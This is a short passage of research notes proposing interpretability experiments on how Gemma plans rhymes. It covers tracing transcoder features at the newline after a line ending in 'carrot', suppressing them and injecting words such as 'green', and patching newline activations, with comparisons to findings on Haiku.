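A first experiment could give the model the carrot line and trace back from the rhyming word it produces, mainly to check whether the newline has features for particular words, as in Haiku, or only for a sound. Researchers could then suppress the features they found and inject a word such as "green", to see whether the model writes a line that leads up to it.

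The graph might contain no rhyme features at the newline even if the transcoders worked perfectly. Ma and Rui found that attention heads copy the rhyme there, and transcoders imitate only MLP layers. The graph may therefore connect features at the rhyme word directly to features near the end of the second line.

Features for particular words at the newline would suggest that Gemma turns the sound into candidate words before it starts the line, as Haiku seems to. If there were none, researchers could patch the newline activations from one first line into another that has the same rhyme but usually leads to a different rhyming word. If Gemma then switched words, it would be storing more than a sound at the newline, and the transcoders would have failed to capture it.
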